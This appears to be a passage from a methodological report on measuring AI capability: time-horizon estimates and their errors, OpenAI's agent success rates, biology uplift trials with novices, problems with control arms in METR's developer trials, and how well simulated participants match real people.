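Why can the horizons be so uncertain while the doubling time stays steady? Let T be the true human time for a task, and suppose the estimate follows

log(estimate) = a + b·log(T).

If b is 1, every estimate is wrong by the same factor, e^a. If b is less than 1, long tasks are underestimated relative to short ones, and if b is greater than 1, they are overestimated relative to short ones.

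Now suppose the true horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, so that after m months it is h₀·2^(m/d). The apparent horizon is then

e^a · h₀^b · 2^(bm/d).

This doubles every d/b months. The constant a does not affect the doubling time. A true doubling time of 5 months appears as 6.25 months when b is 0.8 and as 4 months when b is 1.25.

A constant error still matters to anyone watching for a particular time horizon. If all estimates of human time are 4 times too long, the apparent horizon is two doublings ahead of the true one. With a doubling time of 5 months, systems would seem to reach a 40-hour horizon 10 months before they did.

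ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the people who did the easy tasks would have taken longer on the long tasks than the measured times. That would make b less than 1 and the true doubling time shorter than the published one. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

The benchmark WeirdML uses model-generated times for its 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. Its author could not afford to pay people to do the tasks, and instead asked four leading models how long a median AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach each of five scores from 25% to 95%. The models received the task, the researcher's tools and limits, and examples of AI-written code with their scores. Even so, their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

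With these estimates, the time horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time was 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8.

No measured human times exist for any of the tasks. The author estimated times for three of them before looking at the models' answers, and these estimates were lower than the models' by a factor of 3 for the easiest score and 8 for the hardest. When the author adjusted all the models' estimates to match, the horizons fell by a factor of 3 to 8 and the doubling time rose from 4.8 to 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.4 to 6.8. In the formula, moving from 5.7 to 4.8 corresponds to a b of about 1.19. Over two years, a doubling time of 4.8 months gives 32-fold growth, compared with about 19-fold for 5.7 months.

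It isn't clear that the adjusted figures are better, because they depend on one person's guesses about three tasks. The author also calculated separate horizons for the low, middle and high scores, which should agree if human time is a consistent guide to difficulty for AI. The horizons were shorter for the high scores, and the adjustment widened the gap. The original estimates could have been closer to the truth, or some tasks could suit AI much better than others that take a person equally long, which fits what Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data.

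The formula also assumes that estimates lie exactly on a line. When they scatter around it, a long estimate tends to belong to a task that is shorter than it looks, which is the effect METR noticed at the top of its list. If the logarithms of the true and estimated times follow a joint normal distribution, and a system's success depends only on the true time, the apparent doubling time becomes

d·r²/b,

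where r is the correlation between the two logarithms. With a b of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a true doubling time of 5 months appears as about 4 months.

Scatter can reverse the effect of squeezed estimates. Claude's estimates on Anthropic's tickets were squeezed, which by itself would make progress look too slow. But the correlation was only 0.46, which squares to 0.21. If b were 0.3, a trend built on such estimates would look about 1.4 times too fast. METR's tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, and over that range errors of 3 or 4 times lower the correlation much less. This helps to explain why METR's doubling time changed so little in the reanalysis. An evaluator who wants to correct a trend therefore needs both b and the correlation, measured on tasks like the ones in the trend.

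### OpenAI's success rates by estimated human time

OpenAI has applied estimated human time to its own researchers' work. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. Part of the evidence was that coding agents had become more successful at tasks of several lengths between January and July.

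OpenAI used what it calls an "agentic classifier" to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would take. It did not explain who or what estimated the times, or whether anyone had compared the estimates with recorded work. The classifier may also have made the estimates. If so, a classifier that overrated an agent's output might count a failed task as a success and also put it in a longer time band, which would make long tasks look easier for the agents than they are.

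The company published newer figures in November, in a second *Research acceleration* report (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes says the time bands are based on estimated human effort and mentions an updated methodology, but it doesn't mention any check against measured times.

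The two sets of results are not directly comparable. In September, OpenAI counted tasks as successful even if a person had intervened, as happened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. The November rates count only work that agents finished without intervention.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and this alone could produce a trend as large as the one it reported. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If the routine share of these tasks rises from 26% in March to 72% in October, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents have not improved. OpenAI also reported in September that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks. If the tasks within each band also became harder, the figures would understate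 the agents' progress. Giving agents the same set of tasks every few months would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks they are assigned.

The September results also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and the classifier finds 30 successes, 30 failures and 40 unclear cases. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the unclear cases are all failures and the classifier later identifies half of them, the published rate falls to 37.5% with no change in the agents. Publishing the share of uncertain outcomes for each month would let readers calculate these limits. OpenAI also dropped data points with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users, which removes some of the noisiest results but could leave less data on the longest tasks.

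Errors in the time estimates would put tasks in the wrong bands. If every estimate were double the true time, the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band would really take two to four hours, and the 35% success rate in October would apply to those shorter tasks. If the error stayed the same from March to October, the success rate within each band would still have risen, but the bands would be mislabeled.

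Such labels matter when people compare sources. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI with METR-style horizons projected from a general index of AI capability. The projected horizons were 33 times as long. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Some of it may come from the human times, because OpenAI's and METR's come from different estimators. Errors of 2 to 4 times, like those in METR's studies, could not explain a 33-fold gap by themselves.

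### Time saved and value gained

Even a perfect estimate of unaided time would not show how much more people achieve with AI. A time saving compares two ways of doing the same task, but without AI the person might have done something else. In an internal Anthropic survey cited by METR, staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. In METR's own validation sample, one person judged that 3.5 of 8 code changes would not have been made without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of that person's estimated unaided time.

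METR calls time-consuming work of low value "Cadillac tasks". Suppose someone's time savings factor is 4 and Cadillac tasks account for 47% of the estimated unaided time. If these tasks had no value, the gain on AI-assisted work would be 4 × 0.53, or about 2.1-fold. If each hour of them was worth a quarter of an ordinary hour, the gain would be about 2.6-fold. The judge's time estimates would be the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to get the value of the extra work from another source, such as a survey of the people who asked for it.

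Running several agents at once may add to the problem. The person with the highest factor in METR's study ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at the same time, while the others averaged between about 1.05 and 1.5. METR suspects that working in parallel does save time, but warns that the additional tasks may be less valuable.

People also do much of their work without coding agents, and transcripts don't record that work. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, which speeds up the coding by a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings that AI does not speed up. The day's output would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall factor is 20/8, or 2.5.

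The gap between hours saved and progress made matters especially for safety thresholds on AI research, such as Anthropic's, which concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments. As agents take over some tasks, the ones hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Available computing power also limits how many of the extra ideas researchers can test.

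## Randomised trials and the substitutes for a human control arm

Companies log how long software work takes, but nobody records how often novices succeed at dangerous tasks without AI. That baseline has to come from a trial with a control arm, and a substitute is useful only if it gives roughly the same success rate as real people. Two biology trials from early 2026 provide human results for comparison. Both gave novices AI models from mid-2025, but the benefit of AI was large in one and small or absent in the other.

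### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial reported by Hong and colleagues. In the trial, 5.2% of the people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). The success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the ratios come from Hong and colleagues' paper.

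| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production, with a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

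None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner.

AI looks more helpful when the tasks are split into steps. Hong and colleagues divided four of the five tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21. These results are not independent, because anyone who completes a late step has normally completed the earlier ones. An analysis that used only the furthest step each person reached gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.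 A modest benefit is therefore likely, but the trial was too small to establish one.

In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had forecast that 12.0% of participants would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27.0% with AI. The forecast for the control arm was nearly double the observed rate, but with only 76 people in that arm, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 2.8% to 14.5%, so 12.0% could be right. The forecast for the AI arm was far above that arm's interval of 2.0% to 12.6%. The forecasters' main mistake was overestimating how much AI would help. They expected an uplift of 15 percentage points, more than double the top of the trial's interval for uplift.

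Hong and colleagues had been even more optimistic when they planned the trial. After consulting experts and running pilot tests, they assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Their control-arm estimate for cell culture, 53%, was almost exactly right, but those for molecular cloning (58.5%) and virus production (42%) were more than three times the observed rates. Accuracy on one laboratory task is therefore not enough reason to trust a baseline for a related task.

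### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written questions and programming problems about biology. The research came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and most did one long programming task. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered many written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI.

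The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, not success rates. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high.

On a test of practical virology, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores don't show the best an expert could do.

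The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, against 25.3% for novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Many novices evidently could have gotten a better answer from the models than the one they submitted. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This exception is weak evidence that people add something to the models, because a few participants had found questions from the test online, which led Zhang and colleagues to stop collecting data on it early.

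AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper behind the problem, which they suggest turned a search problem into a reading exercise. The result is a little uncertain, because the instructions to participants accidentally left out a required section and models sometimes refused to help. Still, it illustrates how much an uplift figure can depend on what the control group is given.

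### From test scores to bench work

In both trials, the participants were novices, the AI groups could use several leading models of the same period, and the control groups had the internet without AI. The most obvious difference is that one trial ended with a written answer or a working program, while the other required somebody to carry out the work.

An evaluator who ignored that difference would predict far too high a success rate with AI in the laboratory. The control arm there had 5 successes and 71 failures, or odds of 0.070. Multiplying by 4.16, the effect on the computer-based tasks, gives odds of 0.293, or a success rate of 22.7%. The actual rate with AI was 5.2%. The forecasters' prediction of 27.0% was close to the calculated rate, and they may have reasoned in a similar way from the models' strong test results.

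Factors other than manual skill probably contributed to the gap. Molecular cloning, the one task on which the AI group did slightly worse, required participants to choose the right materials from a list, which models can do in text. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials about as often as the control group. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the knowledge to recognise the models' wrong sequences and reagents. Benchmark questions, by contrast, come from experts who know which terms to use. Participants' use of the models varied widely, but heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like.

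An evaluator who starts from a model's own test score therefore has to make two inferences. The first is from the model alone to a novice using it, who scored about half as high on the molecular biology test. The second is from a correct answer to a working result at the bench, where most of the remaining advantage seems to have disappeared. The advantage left at the bench could differ for newer models, which make fewer errors, or for novices with more practice using them, but only another physical trial would measure it.

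The comparison is also imperfectly controlled, because the participants, their pay and the time they had differed between the studies, and ten of the 57 people in the computer-based study were not randomly assigned.

### Why control arms are failing

Researchers in both biology trials could still find people willing to work without AI, but METR has had more trouble finding such software developers. In its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. In effect, they overestimated the baseline, which is how long the tasks would have taken without AI. A task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 minutes without it on average,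 but a developer who thought AI had saved 20% of the time would estimate about 149.

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit of AI and are very weak evidence of its size, because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

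More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those METR surveyed, 30% to 50% were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem.

One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are like that, and the other half take 10 hours either way. For one task of each kind, AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 12, a saving of 60%. If the developer submits only the 10-hour tasks, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the two arms comparable only for tasks that enter the trial.

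Tasks can also drop out after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had ruled out AI for it, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the work that is slowest to do by hand, the tasks left in the control arm are unusually quick. The baseline is then too short, and AI seems to save less time than it does. Unlike a refusal to submit tasks, this also biases the comparison within the trial, because the two arms no longer contain the same kind of work.

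The overall speed-up in METR's data was about 6%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by an outside analyst, raises this to about 20% by assuming larger effects for underrepresented developers and tasks. These assumptions concern work that the trial did not observe. The analyst chose high values to see how much selection could matter, and did not offer 20% as a best guess.

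The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed also worry that the tools available to control groups keep changing. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, and AI is now becoming part of ordinary software. A control group with "normal tools" in 2023 would have had very different help from one with "normal tools" today.

People's skill with AI changes over time, as do the tools. One practitioner expected little uplift for somebody who had never used generative AI, but more for the same person after six months of learning. Another complained that safety studies often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. A control arm helps measure the first, but estimating the second also requires a prediction of how fast people will learn, which no trial on today's participants can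 supply.

Researchers can fix some of these problems. Practitioners suggested an amnesty after the study, in which control participants can admit without penalty that they used AI, and researchers can exclude their data. But the people who broke the rules may be the ones who were struggling, and removing them would make the control arm look too successful. Another suggestion was to use companies' phased product launches, with people who get a system later serving as the control group for those who get it first. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but more developers would probably refuse to take part. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out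 33 guidelines for such trials.

When a suitable control arm is out of reach, evaluators have several substitutes, and these do not all estimate the same thing.

| Substitute | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Control group from an earlier trial | Unaided success when that trial took place | People, tasks, scoring and non-AI tools have stayed the same |
| Comparison group with an older model | The extra benefit of the new model over the old one | For total uplift, that the old model's own benefit is known |
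| Expert forecast | Experts' beliefs about unaided success | Their errors roughly cancel out |
| Simulated control arm | The success rate of a model told to act as a novice | The model succeeds and fails as real novices would |

### A control group from an earlier trial

Active Site presents its mid-2025 results as a baseline for comparing future ones. METR (2026) similarly notes in a post about the trial that people had disagreed about what novices can do, and that a later finding of, say, 15 points of uplift would now be easier to interpret. Neither recommends that later trials omit a control arm. But an evaluator short of time could give a new model to another group of novices, set the same tasks, and compare their results with those of the 76 people from 2025.

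If the new trial took place in 2027, this would estimate

E[Y₂₀₂₇(1)] − E[Y₂₀₂₅(0)] = uplift in 2027 + (E[Y₂₀₂₇(0)] − E[Y₂₀₂₅(0)]).

The term in brackets is the change in what novices can do without AI. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with the new model, and the unaided rate has risen from 6.6% to 10% because better video guides have appeared. The real uplift is 10 points, but comparing with the old rate gives 13.4. If novices have instead become worse at working without AI, the comparison underestimates the uplift.

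Whether this is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Several of the developers' thresholds compare a system with the tools available in a fixed past year, so for these the measured effect should include the drift. An evaluator who wants to know how much more novices can do now than in 2025 should use a control arm from 2025. Nobody can create one later, so there is a case for running control arms now and storing the results, even if they aren't needed for any current decision.

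Enrolling more people in the new AI arm, even thousands, also would not reduce the past group's sampling error. With only 76 people, the margin of error on the control rate is about 5.6 points either way by the standard formula. Every later study that reused the group would have the same error. If the true unaided rate was 10% and the group fell below it by chance, each study would overstate uplift by 3.4 points, and agreement among them would not show that the estimate was right. Only comparisons between the later AI groups would avoid this error. Statistical methods for combining a past control group with a small new one can reveal drift and reduce the error from both drift and sampling.

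Reusing a control arm also requires keeping the same pass marks. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues relaxed the criterion on the second day for moving on from the warm-up task. After the study ended, but before they knew who was in which arm, they also lowered the standard for virus production. Both changes applied equally to the two arms, so the comparison within the trial remained fair. But a later team that applied the original standards would be comparing its AI group with people who had faced an easier test.

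GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running new trials every six months and identifies a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost. If trials ran that often, the latest control group would never be very old, but evaluators would also have less need to reuse it.

### An older model as the comparison

People who refuse to work without AI may accept an older model. METR tried this in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

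This is the only one of the four substitutes that preserves random assignment. Since everyone does the same task, nobody can withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. People who refuse to work without AI also have less reason to opt out of the study.

The pilot estimates only how much Fable 5 adds to Opus 4.6, not how much either model adds to a person working alone. To estimate Fable 5's speed-up over no AI, an evaluator would have to multiply 1.8 by the speed-up from Opus 4.6 over no AI, measured on the same task with similar people. METR's early 2025 trial cannot provide that figure because it used other tasks and earlier models.

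A chain of such trials, each comparing a model with its predecessor, could connect today's models to an unaided baseline. Four successive ratios of 1.8 multiply to about 10.5. Errors multiply too, so if each ratio were 10% too high, the total would be 46% too high. The chain would also guard against the "boiling frog" problem, in which each increase looks small but the total is large.

A time ratio can also exaggerate a small difference in results. Suppose participants with the old model make nearly all their progress in the first four hours and then improve very slowly. A group that did slightly better with the new model at four hours would match the old model's group at eight, and so appear twice as fast. Publishing the results at each hour alongside the ratio lets readers see whether this has happened.

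For some thresholds, an older model is the right comparison. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. An evaluator could approximate this by giving the control arm a model from that year, if the developer has kept it available. But today's participants have several more years of experience using AI, so they would probably do better than participants in 2023 would have done with the same model.

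### Forecasts and simulated novices

Expert forecasts are cheap and can cover people whom researchers cannot recruit, but they measure what experts believe, and only a trial can show whether the experts are right. In the laboratory trial, the forecast of 12.0% for the control arm was within the sampling error, but it would have been a poor replacement for the real control group. Subtracting it from the measured 5.2% with AI gives an uplift of −6.8 points, which would suggest that AI made novices perform much worse. With the real control group, the difference was −1.4 points.

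Forecasting both arms would have distorted the result even more. The forecast was 5.4 points too high for the control arm and 21.8 points too high for the AI arm, so the estimated uplift would have been 16.4 points too high. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science. If that holds for AI, experts predict unaided performance more reliably than the effect of AI. But a single trial with nine successes is not enough to establish this, and the developers in METR's study badly misjudged their own unaided times.

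A fully simulated control arm requires a model that misses the questions novices would miss, and the results from Zhang and colleagues show how much its score would have to fall. On the test about human pathogens, models working alone averaged 41.1%, while novices without AI scored 10.4%. To match the novices, a model would have to get wrong about three quarters of the questions it normally answers correctly. If it scored 30% instead, the measured uplift on that test would shrink from 30.9 points to 11.3. Whether models can imitate novices this well needs to be tested against human data.

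In a computer-based task, the simulated novice can at least produce a real outcome, because it submits an answer that can be checked against an answer key. In a laboratory task, a language model can only describe what a novice would do, and somebody then has to judge whether it would have worked. If the judge is another model, the control arm's success rate is one model's prediction of whether the actions predicted by the other would succeed, and it could easily contain the error that the forecasters made.

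Uplift studies have so far relied on human participants. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners in the summer of 2025, 15 were randomised trials that compared people with and without AI. Paskov and colleagues mention simulated profiles as a way to explore how different kinds of people might behave. Using models for this, or to pilot tasks, is much less risky than using them as a control arm, because no estimate of uplift depends on how closely the model resembles a novice.

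An evaluator could start by testing a simulated novice on the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used. Their control participants averaged 5.1% on the virology test and 58.2% on the long problem for which they had the key paper. A simulated novice with the same materials should show a similar gap, and a model trained before the results were published could not have memorised them. Success would support using the simulator on similar written tasks, but would be much weaker evidence that it works for bench work, where even pilot tests misled the researchers about two of the three core tasks.

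## Simulated people compared with real people

Researchers in psychology, education, medicine and customer service have run many tests comparing simulated participants with real people. The results show which parts of human behaviour the simulations reproduce and which they miss.

### Three ways to make a simulated participant

The easiest method is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. It can be one line or a whole life story. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared four conditions: no persona, an instruction to act as a human participant in a psychology study, a persona with details such as age and occupation drawn from the original study's participants, and those details plus an invented biography.

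Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on records of what people did. Centaur, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments.

A digital twin simulates one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made each twin by putting a person's answers to more than 500 questions into the prompt, about 128,000 characters in all. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and reactions to classic experiments. The twin and the person then both answered new questions.

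With any of these methods, an evaluator can run the model many times and count the answers, or ask it to estimate what share of people would choose each option. The second approach is closer to a forecast because the model doesn't simulate individual people's answers.

Repeated runs produce less variety than one might expect. *The Average Patient* (2026) proves a limit on it:

H(all answers) ≤ H(persona) + the sum of H(each answer | persona).

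Here H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. Personas that differ only in which of four severity levels they name contribute at most 2 bits. In the earlier example of a model that plays the same second-year student 500 times, the persona never changes, so it contributes 0 bits. The 500 "students" differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, not because some studied harder or have worked in a laboratory.

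### Four standards of fidelity

A simulated group can match a real one in its average answer, the spread of its answers, the differences between its subgroups, and how strongly it responds to a treatment. A simulator that matches on one of these measures can still fail on the others.

Many safety-relevant tasks are pass or fail, so the baseline from a simulated control arm depends on the spread of skill in the group as well as the average. If novices' skill at a task follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and the task requires a skill of 75, about 5% of novices will succeed. A simulated group with the same mean and half the standard deviation would succeed less than once in 2,000 attempts.

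Differences between subgroups matter because some thresholds concern novices and others experts. The response to treatment matters whenever an evaluator simulates both the treatment and control arms.

### From early optimism to larger tests

Early results were encouraging. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short biographies based on real American survey respondents, and its answers reproduced many of the differences in opinion between groups. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, which was at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

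Later studies reported similar successes, with limits. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, but lower accuracy for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) found that simulated participants reproduced published findings about media more often when the original effect was large. Peng and colleagues list exaggerated effect sizes among the known faults of simulated participants. A high correlation between simulated and real effects can hide this exaggeration.

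*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of how well models predict people's average answers. It combines 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and risky choices, and scores 45 models on how well they predict the share of people giving each answer. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than assuming all answers were equally common. For example, if 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a prediction of 60% and 40% is halfway between an even split and the real one, so it scores about 50.

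The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Current models may well do better, since scores rose with model size and general knowledge. More reasoning before answering barely raised scores.

Part of the problem comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree, but lowered them on questions where opinion is widely split. Hu and colleagues explain that text-prediction training heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so the model learns to cover minority answers. Assistant training, by contrast, can highly reward a model for concentrating on one preferred answer.

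Even the best models often scored below 0 on questions about Machiavellian traits and conspiracy beliefs. Hu and colleagues link these low scores to safety training. This weakens one argument for simulated participants, that they could represent the malicious people no study can recruit, because a model trained to be honest and harmless may be an especially poor stand-in for them.

Hu and colleagues also found that scores fell by 1 to 5 points on average, depending on the model, when a model had to predict the answers of a particular group instead of the whole population. The loss was about 10 points for groups defined by religious practice and about 1 point for men and women. These figures probably overstate the usual loss, because the test used questions on which groups differ most.

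Effects were harder still for the models that Liu and colleagues tested. They rebuilt 12 well-known psychology experiments, ran ten models through them with each of the four personas, and applied the original statistical tests. For each test, they converted the human and the simulated results into probabilities that an effect exists, π_h and π_a, and defined agreement as

π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a).

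If the simulated results were completely inconclusive, π_a and the agreement would both be 0.5, whatever the human result. None of the 40 combinations of model and persona reached 0.5. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details, scored 0.497. On a separate measure of how closely effect sizes matched, where 1 is a perfect match, the highest score was about 0.25. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so these are not the best results possible, but the more expensive models did no better than the cheaper ones. The models' training data also probably included these famous experiments, which should have improved their scores.

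Adding demographic details improved agreement for nine of the ten models. The invented biographies did not clearly improve it further, and instructing the model only to act as a human reduced agreement for some models.

### People who are too alike

*The Average Patient* compared the spread of answers from 17 models playing psychiatric patients with the spread from real people who had filled in the same questionnaires. One questionnaire asks about nine symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Two patients with the same total can have very different illnesses. One might sleep badly and have lost interest in things, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate.

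The simulated patients had almost every symptom at a middling level. Real people with fairly severe depression answered "not at all" 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 0% to 4.5% for the models. Across the questionnaires, real people with the same total score differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated people did.

The most informative comparison is with a study in which uninjured students answered as if they had been hurt, after hearing that an injury would lower their tuition. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. For the models, the figure was at most 0.37, so pretending alone doesn't explain the models' low rate.

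The uniformity of simulated people can distort a test of an AI system. An AI agent that assesses patients put only a quarter of simulated patients in the severity band named in their persona. When each simulated patient described a real person's symptom profile, the figure was about half. The real profiles also restored half to two thirds of the variation missing from the interviews, but using them requires collecting data from real people first.

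Digital twins are based on far more information than a one-line persona, so they should have less of this fault. Peng and colleagues compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, with distance measured as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well twins reproduce the differences between people on the same question.

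| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers added almost no accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They helped distinguish one person from another, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. The simulated twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Changing the underlying model, including to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made no large difference.

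The twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which is about the error expected from asking only eight to ten people.

An earlier study of digital twins reported much higher correlations, but it measured them across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Nearly everybody agrees more with "I care about my family" than with "I enjoy paying fines". If a model gave the same typical answers for everyone, those answers would therefore correlate well with each person's answers across a long questionnaire, without distinguishing one person from another.

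Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. People tend to stay with whatever option is already selected, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think training leakage probably explains the difference.

### Imitating people who know less

An uplift baseline most needs simulated novices who fail where real ones would, but opinion surveys seldom test for this. Peng and colleagues found early signs of a problem, as their digital twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with objectively correct answers. Education researchers have studied the problem most closely, because simulated pupils could help train teachers and test tutoring software.

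*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports a pilot in which six models answered reading questions in the role of a fifth-grader (about ten years old). Real pupils got 68.7% right, while the models got 95.6% to 98.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newest models, scored highest. A reading assistant that raised real pupils' scores to 90% would seem to do harm if they were compared with a simulated control arm that scored 97%. Simulating both arms wouldn't help either, because simulated pupils who already score 97% can gain at most 3 points.

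Telling a model to act as a weak student has little effect on its accuracy. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models exam questions in medicine, English, reading and mathematics, with instructions to act as a weak, average or strong student. Accuracy typically changed by less than 1 percentage point. On the medical questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94.6% with no role to 93.9% as a weak student, while GPT-4.1's rose from 89.5% to 90.6%.

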